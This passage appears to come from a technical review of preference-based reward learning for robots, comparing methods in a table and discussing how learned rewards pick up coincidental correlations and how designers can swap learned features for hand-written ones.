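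| Decision tree | No comparison with written features | Failed in two of four tasks with human answers | Every rule |
| Feature traces | Better generalisation than learning from demonstrations alone | Failed with a cup beside the laptop; editing the scene solved it | Plots |
| Unlabelled trajectories | Not measured | Not measured | Almost nothing |
| Language model | Higher true reward in most simulated tests | Partly measured, by moving goals and objects | Names and code |

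The two methods with the best evidence that they avoid learning coincidences both use more than people's choices between clips. One edits the scene to remove the coincidence, and the other uses a language model to estimate what usually matters. A method that learns only from comparisons can do neither, so the designer has to provide varied clips. For instance, Katz's team could have changed the other car's path between queries.

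*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* restricts the learned reward function by penalising rewards that are very large or change abruptly from step to step. This makes extreme values less likely, but the function can still learn a wrong reward from a coincidence if that reward is small and smooth.

In an experiment with about a hundred answers per person, a learned feature is probably most useful for helping the designer find a feature to write by hand. The designer can add a learned feature, check whether predictions on new clips improve, and then look for a formula that does the same job. If the network's output depends mostly on the car's position on the road, a feature for the preferred lane may replace it. The reward is then readable again, with one new weight to learn instead of 600 numbers. If no formula comes close, the designer can keep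 the network but should test it on clips from other scenes before a robot optimises it.
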